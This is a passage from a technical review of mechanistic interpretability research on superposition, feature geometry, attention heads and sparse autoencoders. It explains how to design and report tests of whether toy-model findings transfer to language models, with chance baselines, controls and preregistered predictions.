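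The first token's vector also differed between the versions of GPT-2 Medium with and without LayerNorm. With LayerNorm, its length grew from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer, far above the lengths at other positions, so including the first token in a geometric measurement could let this one vector dominate the result. Without LayerNorm, its length stayed between about 300 and 500. Many heads direct much of their attention to the first token, and the share that do so fell only from 55% to 45% without LayerNorm.

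### Coordinates that should not matter

A transformer's residual stream should have no privileged basis. Rotating the stream should not change the model's output, because the weight matrices that read from it and write to it can undo the rotation, as in the earlier example with two matrices. RMSNorm with a single learned scale doesn't prevent this, since a rotation doesn't change a vector's length.

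Trained transformers violate this expectation. Tim Dettmers had found coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than any others. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 dimensions. A typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values. If features point in random directions, the entries in each activation vector should be roughly normally distributed, with a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when the same activations were randomly rotated.

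LayerNorm's mean subtraction and separate scales depend on the axes, but they don't seem to explain the extreme values, because a model trained with a rotation-invariant RMSNorm had values at least as extreme. Limited numerical precision doesn't seem to explain them either. Rotating the weights of a trained model barely changed its loss, and models trained with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks performed as well as the normal one, which also shows that the transformer doesn't need special axes.

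The remaining possible cause was the Adam optimiser, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient. If the gradient is $(3, 4)$, plain gradient descent moves along that direction, but Adam's first step moves both weights by the same amount, along $(1, 1)$. If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes $(5, 0)$, Adam moves along it. Training with Adam therefore depends on the choice of axes, even though the architecture does not. Elhage and colleagues treated this explanation as provisional because they had not trained with another optimiser.

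In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent, which uses the gradient without rescaling it separately for each weight. According to Caples, gradient descent does not oppose features that lie along the axes, but a model is extremely unlikely to start with such features by chance because so many other directions are possible. Caples doesn't explain why Adam's treatment of the axes aligns features with them.

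A privileged basis is compatible with the toy model's pentagons and opposite pairs, because rotating the coordinates doesn't change angles. But it can make angles measured between activations misleading. Suppose two vectors in 1,280 dimensions are unrelated except in one coordinate, where both are 20, and their other entries have a typical size of 1. Their cosine is about $400/1{,}679 = 0.24$, far more than chance would produce. Subtracting the average activation before measuring the cosine would remove this similarity.

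### Attention averages over positions

For fixed attention weights, a head is linear. Its output at one position is

$$\sum_j A_j\,(x_j W_{VO}),$$

where $x_j$ is the normalised vector at position $j$, $A_j$ is its attention weight, and $W_{VO}$ is the product of the value and output matrices. As Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, points out, such a weighted average cannot be longer than the longest vector in it.

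Averaging across tokens creates feature overlaps that are absent from the toy model's data. In that model, two features that are never active together can point in opposite directions without causing error. But if each feature is active in a different token and an attention head gives both tokens equal weight, the average contains half of each feature, so they cancel out. Attention can therefore make features interfere when they occur in the same stretch of text, even if they never occur in the same token. This may be one reason why opposite pairs are hard to find among token vectors, although nobody has tested it.

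Averaging over tokens also makes features less sparse. If each token independently has a 5% chance of containing a feature, an even average over 20 tokens contains it 64% of the time, at a small fraction of its strength. The average also loses the pairing between features and tokens. An even average over "red", "car", "blue" and "house" is the same whichever object is red, unless an earlier layer has combined each colour with its object or marked their positions.

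These problems are worst when attention is spread widely. In Emadi's three training runs of a 774-million-parameter model, the average largest attention weight at a position rose from 0.010 to 0.174 early in training. At that stage, most heads were still averaging over many tokens. A head that attends to a single token passes on that token's features unmixed, and $W_{VO}$ transforms them the same way for every input.

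Attention weights depend on the input, so a feature can influence both what a head copies and how much of it. Suppose a feature of strength $f$ gives its token a score of $2f$, and the only competing token has a score of 2. At $f = 1$, the token's weight is 0.5 and the head copies the feature at a strength of 0.5. At $f = 2$, the weight is 0.88 and the copied strength is 1.76. Doubling the feature's strength therefore multiplies the copied strength by about 3.5, unlike in the toy model, where readings are proportional to feature strength.

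Feature directions are still useful for explaining attention scores. If the vectors at the two positions are sums of features, the score before the softmax is a sum of contributions from pairs of features, one from each position. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread use this sum to identify which pairs make a head attend to a token. With 100 active features at each position, however, there are 10,000 pairs, so small overlaps can add up.

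### Do heads share features as neurons do?

Perhaps attention heads can share features, as neurons can. Researchers call this attention-head superposition, meaning that one attention behavior is spread over several heads and each head takes part in several behaviors. The results from the first toy model of it turned out to have another explanation.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan trained one-layer transformers on rules such as "if 0 came earlier, 1 is followed by 4" and "if 0 came earlier, 2 is followed by 5". A head that attends to the 0 copies the same information in both cases, so it cannot produce both answers. When there were more conflicting rules than heads, the models spread every rule over at least two heads.

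Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* reported that two heads can follow many such rules exactly. One head attends to the current token and raises the score of the answer that would be correct if 0 had come earlier. If there is a 0, the other head attends to it and writes nothing; otherwise, it attends to the current token and cancels the first head's output. Trained models divided the rules between the heads less neatly, but the researchers were no longer sure that "superposition" was the right description.

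Greenspan and Wynroe's *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* proposes a different task, in which the answer depends on a pair of earlier tokens with values from 1 to 4. In their example, one head attends to the first available token in the order 2, 3, 4, 1, and the other in the reverse order, 1, 4, 3, 2. If the text contains 3 and 4, one head attends to the 3. This rules out a 2, so the head raises the scores of the answers for the pairs 3–1, 3–3 and 3–4. The other head attends to the 4, which rules out a 1, so it raises the scores for 4–2, 4–3 and 4–4. Only the answer for 3 and 4 gets a higher score from both heads. The heads combine their outputs, but a shortage of heads can't fully explain why, since a single head with at least four dimensions could also solve the task.

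A model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) is closest to the 2022 toy. It has five attention features, each with a pattern $A_i$ (where to attend) and a matrix $O_i$ (what to copy), and it must combine them into two heads. A learned vector $u_i$ sets how much feature $i$ uses each head. Because the model uses the same vectors to combine the patterns and the matrices, its output before a final ReLU is

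$$\sum_{i,j} (u_i \cdot u_j)\, A_i X O_j,$$

where $X$ contains the vectors at all positions. The terms with $i = j$ are the intended behavior, and the others are interference, in proportion to the overlap between $u_i$ and $u_j$. This is the 2022 model with heads in place of hidden dimensions, so it is unsurprising that its features had a very similar geometry. Superposition appeared only when the matrices were sparse.

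The toy model's geometry cannot carry over unchanged to a standard transformer, because a softmax never produces negative attention weights. Opposite or pentagonal vectors $u_i$ have negative entries, which would give some tokens negative weights. The toy model also receives the attention patterns as inputs, whereas a real head has to compute them.

### Tests of head superposition in language models

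In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 100,000 features to imitate an attention layer in an 18-layer transformer, allowing each feature to use any combination of the layer's heads. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same error, and its features were harder to interpret. They also found that an autoencoder trained on two layers together needed about half as many active features as two autoencoders trained on the layers separately.

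The researchers describe the work as preliminary and treat the single-head comparison as moderate evidence for superposition. The unrestricted transcoder has more freedom, so some advantage was inevitable. It can also use negative combinations of attention patterns, which individual heads cannot produce. The result is stronger evidence that behaviors are spread over several heads than that the model has too few heads for its behaviors.

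He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced the attention layers of Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B with thousands of simpler attention units, each of which writes in a single direction. About 25% of these units corresponded to behavior spread over several original heads. One unit, for example, predicts a repeated "you" and draws almost equally on two Pythia heads. Because both heads already copy repeated text, they might be duplicating each other's work, which isn't the kind of sharing that the toy models predict. If the behavior is spread out because the model has too few heads, models retrained with more heads should have fewer units that draw on several heads.

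He and colleagues also cite evidence that one head can have several functions: some heads that continue sequences, such as Monday to Tuesday, also handle acronyms and copying. But *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) notes that a head can look uninterpretable for several reasons, which are hard to separate in language models because nobody knows the underlying features. Language models provide some evidence for the general idea that heads share work, but none for the polygons.

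The 2024 toy model skips computing where to attend, which remains the hardest step to explain. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reconstruct attention patterns from matched pairs of query and key features. About 1,000 features for continuing repeated text accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, no matter how many features the researchers allowed, and the result was still not accurate enough.

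## How should a transfer test be designed and reported?

Many results so far are hard to interpret because they lack an adequate comparison. The token vectors of language models have a mean squared overlap of about $1/m$, as the toy model predicts, but so do random vectors. The search for belief states in Gemma compared its candidates with only three random groups. A transfer test should include adequate comparisons from the start.

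A transfer test could, for example, check the toy models' prediction that rare features overlap with others more than common features of similar importance do. None of the studies described so far tested this in a language model.

### From a prediction to an intervention

Researchers should first write down what they expect, how large the effect should be, and what result would refute the prediction. For example, they could predict that words that occur a tenth as often have at least 10% more squared overlap with unrelated words, and count any smaller increase as evidence against the toy model. The 10% is a placeholder, and a toy model trained with the same frequencies could supply a better figure. A vaguer prediction, such as "packing should depend on frequency", would fit almost any outcome.

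The next step is to add parts of a language model to the toy model one at a time, such as correlated inputs, attention, normalisation and next-token prediction. If the geometry disappears when researchers add a part, that part is the likely cause. But parts can interact. In the toy MLP of Jeong and colleagues, ReLU produced strong continuity only when combined with residual connections. Testing all 16 combinations of four parts, with three random starts each, takes 48 runs, or eight hours at ten minutes per run. If larger models make this too slow, researchers can at least add each part to the toy model by itself and remove each part from the full model by itself.

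A small transformer also allows a randomised experiment. Researchers could pick 200 words of similar frequency, choose half of them at random, and delete nine tenths of the passages that contain the chosen words. Because the choice is random, the two halves should not differ systematically in other ways. But the rare words get fewer training updates, so their vectors may stay closer to their random starting values. Researchers could check for this with a second run ten times as long, testing whether the difference in overlap remains once the rare words have had about as many updates as the common words had in the first run.

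Researchers then measure the same quantity in pretrained models. If they estimate the language model's features with a sparse autoencoder, a fair comparison would require running one on the toy model too, to check whether the pentagons still appear in the estimated features. If they don't, failing to find pentagons in a language model is very weak evidence that it lacks them.

To test for a shared cause, researchers could continue training a released model on the thinned text. Research on interference weights has followed much of this sequence, from toy models to a one-layer transformer, but has not yet measured how these weights affect a deep model's loss.

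### Working out the chance level

The typical absolute cosine between random directions, $\sqrt{2/(\pi m)}$, follows from the average squared overlap of $1/m$. Positive and negative cosines are equally likely, so the cosine $c$ has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{m}$. In many dimensions $c$ is close to normally distributed, and the mean absolute value of such a variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation. Therefore

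$$\mathbb{E}|c| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi m}}.$$

| Dimensions | Mean absolute cosine by chance | A score of 0.13 as a multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.4 |
| 64 | 0.100 | 1.3 |
| 256 | 0.050 | 2.6 |
| 4,096 | 0.012 | 10.4 |

Raw cosines from models of different widths are not comparable because the chance level depends on width. In the continuity results of Jeong and colleagues, the small transformer with 256 dimensions and Llama's value matrix both score 0.13. Although that score looks low, it is ten times the chance level for Llama.

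A multiple of chance doesn't measure the size of an effect, either. Two directions with a cosine of 0.13 are 82.5 degrees apart, and one accounts for only 1.7% of the other's squared length. The average over 31 pairs of neighbouring layers in Llama would vary by only about 0.002 by chance, so the value matrices are clearly not aligned at random, but the alignment is weak. An average can also hide a strong local effect. Four pairs with a cosine of 0.95 and 27 at the chance level would give the same average of 0.13.

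The chance level rises when researchers search for the best match. Among 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the one closest to a given direction has a cosine of about 0.07, more than five times the average magnitude. The formula also assumes that all directions are equally likely, which is false for many real activations. A few very large coordinates or a shared average can raise every cosine. In that case, random pairs of the model's own vectors are a better baseline than random directions.

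### A concept geometry that random words reproduce

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea of feature directions to categories such as "animal". It found that in Gemma-2B, the direction for "animal" was perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "animal", and that categories formed polytopes. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) ran the same code on other inputs.

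They built five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated words each and found the same right angles and polytopes. Joy and sadness also appeared perpendicular, although we would expect opposites to point in roughly opposite directions. When they replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with random numbers, the animal categories still formed polytopes.

The right angles come largely from a preprocessing step called whitening,

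$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\big(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma]\big),$$

where $\gamma(y)$ is the output vector of token $y$. Whitening rescales the space so that the token vectors vary equally in every direction, which makes most of them nearly perpendicular. Suppose three tokens have perpendicular unit vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$, and someone groups them under an invented word, "blegg". If the category's vector is their average, $\ell = (a+b+c)/3$, then

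$$\ell \cdot (a - \ell) = \tfrac13 - \tfrac13 = 0.$$

Park and colleagues found this relation for animals and mammals, and it holds for any grouping. (Golechha and colleagues use the sum of the vectors in their version of this example, but the product is zero only with the average.) Gemma-2B has more tokens than dimensions (2,048), so the relation is only approximate there, with typical deviations of about $1/\sqrt{2048} \approx 0.02$.

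The polytopes are even less informative, because any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, and random points in 2,048 dimensions practically never lie in one plane. The toy model's pentagons are much more informative, because a pentagon fits in two dimensions, whereas five random directions in a large space would span five.

These controls show that this measurement couldn't have detected the absence of a concept hierarchy in Gemma. Gemma may still have one, but evidence for a special arrangement would have to be clearly stronger than what nonsense categories and random matrices produce.

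A control can also separate a generic part of a result from a learned part. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri, 2026) reports that when a language model's scores for all tokens are sorted, the score at rank $r$ closely follows $\mu - \alpha \log r$, with an $R^2$ above 0.99. Sorted random numbers from a normal distribution fit almost equally well, so the curve's shape is weak evidence about language models. The slope $\alpha$ is more informative because it rises from about 0.2 in untrained models to between 1.4 and 1.7 in trained ones, but doubling all the scores also doubles the slope. A baseline with the same spread as the trained model's scores would show how much of the increase is due to more than scale.

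### Random transformers and nearly frozen autoencoders

A transfer test that uses sparse autoencoders needs controls for the autoencoder too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies. In some copies, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In others, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised the other weights, or used the models' weights from before training.

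A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, and a language model then used each description to judge which marked tokens activated the feature. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for these judgements overlapped between trained and randomised models. They fell to near chance only when every occurrence of a token got a new random embedding. A random transformer still gives each token a consistent vector, and a feature that responds to one particular word is easy to describe.

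The trained models' features did respond to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, while the randomised models' features mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. The trained models had learned something that the description score largely failed to measure. The gap in that score between trained and randomised models was also wider in smaller models, so a control that works at one scale may stop working at another.

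Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and restricted the autoencoder instead. In their best-known control, each feature direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on automated descriptions, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 on detecting a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on editing facts.

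This is a serious problem for the scores, but the directions were not completely frozen. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so training could still change the directions a lot. Fixing them completely is a stricter test. It lowered the share of variance explained from 0.85 to 0.58 and the editing score from about 0.73 to about 0.6, while concept detection stayed at 0.70 in one comparison. Of these three scores, concept detection is the least informative about learned directions.

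Other tests separate trained models from random ones more clearly. Shi and colleagues review a study of transformers trained on chess games, where researchers know which facts about the board a model should represent. Autoencoders recovered the board with a score of 0.85 on the trained model and 0.01 on a random model.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested four types of autoencoder on synthetic activations with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When all features were equally frequent, one type recovered 99.9% of the feature directions, while another explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 directions. With more realistic, uneven frequencies, three of the four types recovered 7–9% of the directions and the best recovered 43%, nearly all of them among the most frequent features.

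They argue that adding realistic correlations would only make recovery harder. But the synthetic data may already have more interference between features than a language model's activations do. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, the interference in one reading has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{20/100} = 0.45$, compared with 0.16 for 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions. Whether an autoencoder's failure on toy data carries over to language models therefore also needs to be tested.

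Each control removes something different, so the right choice depends on the claim:

| Control | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | All structure in the vectors | The number of dimensions |
| Shuffled labels or nonsense categories | The link between vectors and meanings | The model's own vectors |
| Random weights | Everything the model learned | The architecture and the text |
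| Fixed autoencoder directions | What the autoencoder learned about directions | The trained model and the rest of the autoencoder |

### When a measure works only on the toy

A transfer test can also include a positive control, which shows that the method finds a structure when it is there. For example, in Conjecture's 2022 interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge generated artificial activations from twice as many features as dimensions. The features were correlated and occurred with unequal frequencies, and a simple autoencoder could recover them.

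Recovery depended on choosing the right dictionary size and penalty on activity. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the researchers looked for signs of a good choice that they could check without knowing those features. They tracked how many autoencoder neurons never activated, where the loss stayed flat as the penalty increased, and how closely dictionaries of different sizes agreed. On the toy data, all three signs indicated roughly the right settings.

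The plots looked quite different for a six-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia. Even the largest dictionaries had no inactive neurons, the loss had no obvious peak, and dictionaries of different sizes often learned different features. Conjecture listed many possible reasons, including dictionaries that were too small, noise, incomplete training, and model features that have no fixed directions.

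Sharkey later wrote that the autoencoders on the language model were probably undertrained. A follow-up on a much smaller language model gave plots closer to those of the toy model. Poor measurement was therefore probably at least partly responsible for the first result, which had looked like a failure of the toy model's assumptions. Researchers could check for this problem by adding a few artificial features with known directions to a language model's real activations. If the autoencoder doesn't recover those, its failure to find other features isn't evidence that they are absent.

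Sharkey also regretted publishing an estimate that the model, with 256 dimensions, held more than 100,000 features. The report had called the evidence very weak, but many readers still took the number too seriously.

### Separate training runs have different axes

Directions found in one model may also fail to carry over to a separately trained version of it. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) studied a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters that tracked nested brackets, alongside Pythia-70m, which is available in nine separately trained versions. McCann trained an autoencoder on one version of Pythia and applied it to the others. In most layers, it did worse than always predicting the average activation.

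McCann then collected activations from two versions on the same text, as matrices $A_1$ and $A_2$, and found the rotation that best maps one onto the other:

$$R = \arg\min_{O^{T}O = I} \|A_2 O - A_1\|_F.$$

After this rotation, the same autoencoder explained 85–99% of the variance. The rotation was large, with a measured average distance of 31.99 from the identity. This is about what a random rotation would give in $m = 512$ dimensions, since $\|R - I\|_F^2 = 2m - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)$ for any rotation and a random one has a trace near zero, which puts it about $\sqrt{2m} = 32$ from the identity.

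This is what one would expect if training starts from random weights and nothing in the architecture fixes the axes of the residual stream. McCann goes further and calls the rotations statistically indistinguishable from random ones, based on this distance and the eigenvalues. Both tests are weak, because a matrix that only moves every coordinate along by one place would pass them. McCann separately checked that no reordering of the coordinates comes close to matching the rotations. Special coordinates like those Elhage and colleagues found could still exist, since a few dozen of them would barely change the distance.

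Good reconstruction after rotation is also limited evidence that two models share features. In the bracket model, the autoencoder explained 94–98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations, compared with 98–99% for rotated activations from another run. Most of the recovery may therefore come from matching the covariance. A stricter test checks whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia, the average correlation rose from 0.01–0.08 to 0.25–0.44 after rotation. The models seem to share some features, but many don't match.

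In the study, autoencoders trained separately on different versions of Pythia had closely matching directions even without a rotation, with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. This is puzzling because if the models' axes differ by a random rotation, the autoencoders' directions should differ too, and the best match among 4,096 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.16. McCann concludes that the directions agree but the parts of the autoencoders that read activations do not. The directions may also match because the autoencoders started from the same random directions and moved little, as Korznikov and colleagues observed in their own training. Retraining the autoencoders from different starting points would show whether this is the cause.

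It is safest for transfer tests to compare quantities that a rotation cannot change, such as the angles between a model's own feature directions. Researchers can then check whether "December" is as close to "January" in one model as in another, without comparing the two models' vectors directly.

When there are few vectors, a fitted rotation can align them closely even if they are unrelated. Twelve random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so some rotation will map them almost exactly onto any other twelve random vectors, with an average cosine above 0.99. Aligning two models' vectors for the twelve months this way would therefore not show that the models represent months similarly. Researchers need many more activations than dimensions, and should test the rotation on data they didn't use to fit it.

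### Committing to predictions in advance

McCann set four numerical thresholds before analysing the bracket model. One required a description of the model's algorithm to match the model's outputs with an average divergence below 0.0001. The measured divergence was 0.000174, and McCann reported a near miss without changing the threshold.

The other three thresholds were much less useful within a single run, because a threshold set in advance is valuable only if the result could miss it. One required the description's weights to match the trained model's, which they did by construction because the description was the trained model itself with its normalisation merged into the weights. For the remaining two, McCann first used gradients to predict the effect of removing each component, but the predictions correlated poorly with the measured effects. McCann then switched to a method whose predictions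 mathematically equal the measured effects, apart from rounding, so the model was certain to pass. McCann states this openly.

The same thresholds became real tests when McCann compared separate runs. The required correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.99, but the results were 0.52 to 0.69. McCann proposed the rotation as an explanation after seeing these failures, so it is an exploratory finding rather than a confirmed prediction.

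In an informal study from the same year, a researcher trained small transformers on seven kinds of sequence and proposed that a feature is present in the residual stream exactly when the next token depends on it. The researcher published numerical predictions for two of the tasks before training on them. In a maze, a model choosing the next step needs to know its current position and its destination, but not where it started. The researcher therefore predicted that a probe would identify the starting cell at most 0.10 better in the trained model than in an untrained one. The difference was 0.15, so the prediction failed.

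The author then revised the theory to allow for attention copying early tokens forward even when they are useless, and predicted two results for web-server logs. The model retained the size of the first request, as predicted. It also retained a running count of large responses, which the author had predicted would be absent. The difference was 0.29, and 0.22 after the author corrected for position in the sequence. Without the dated predictions, the author could easily have presented the revised theory as the original one.

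### Replication inside the toy

Repeating a toy experiment tests whether the toy result is reliable, not whether it holds in a language model. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, for example, reproduced only the artificial-data half of the 2022 autoencoder report and did not address the difficulties with the language model.

Stevinson and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples, small input changes that fool a classifier, work by exploiting interference between features that share dimensions. They tested this in a toy classifier, and another group later reproduced all three of their main claims: the best attacks pointed in the direction predicted by the feature overlaps, the classifier became easier to fool as more features shared each dimension, and attacks worked better across separately trained models when the inputs were correlated.

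The direction of each effect was more stable than its size. In a five-dimensional classifier with two features per dimension, 87% of inputs withstood the attack in the original study and 71% did in the replication, which used a stronger attack. A quantitative law that changes with the attack settings in the toy model can't precisely predict the result in a transformer.

The replication also improved a baseline by considering only the random directions that fooled the classifier. The average cosine between these directions and the best attack was 0.64 in the smallest classifier and 0.21 in the largest, compared with nearly 0 for random directions overall. The direction predicted by the theory was still a much better match, with a cosine close to 1. But part of the original contrast came from comparing successful attacks with unsuccessful ones, because most random directions don't fool the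 classifier.

None of this shows that interference makes language models vulnerable. In a transfer test, researchers would have to measure feature overlaps in a transformer, use them to predict which attacks succeed, and then check whether reducing the overlaps makes the model more robust at the same accuracy.

### What a report should state

A report should give the number of training runs and say whether it shows a typical run or, like several of Elhage and colleagues' results, the best one. Evaluation also adds noise. In an audit described by Shi and colleagues, repeated scores for the same autoencoder varied by 0.2% on one measure and 23% on another. The audit counts a difference between two single scores as reliable only if it is at least about 3.9 times this variation, or 90% of the score on the noisier measure.

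To judge the scale of a test, readers need the parameter count, the width of the measured space, the layer, the length of training, and whether the researchers measured before or after normalisation. They need the width to calculate the cosine expected by chance.

A report should give each result alongside its chance level and an effect size measured in terms of the model's performance, such as the change in loss after an intervention. Statistical significance is a poor substitute when there are millions of comparisons, because even tiny effects can be significant. With 500 million independent pairs of directions in 4,096 dimensions, an average cosine of 0.0001 would be more than 100 standard errors from zero but far too small to matter.

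Researchers should also list the parts they couldn't remove without breaking the model, such as the residual connections in Jeong and colleagues' small transformer.

A report should include the layers, models and measures for which researchers did not find the geometry. If they test 20 layers, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. A circle found in one layer is therefore weak evidence unless it reappears in a second model or in new training runs.
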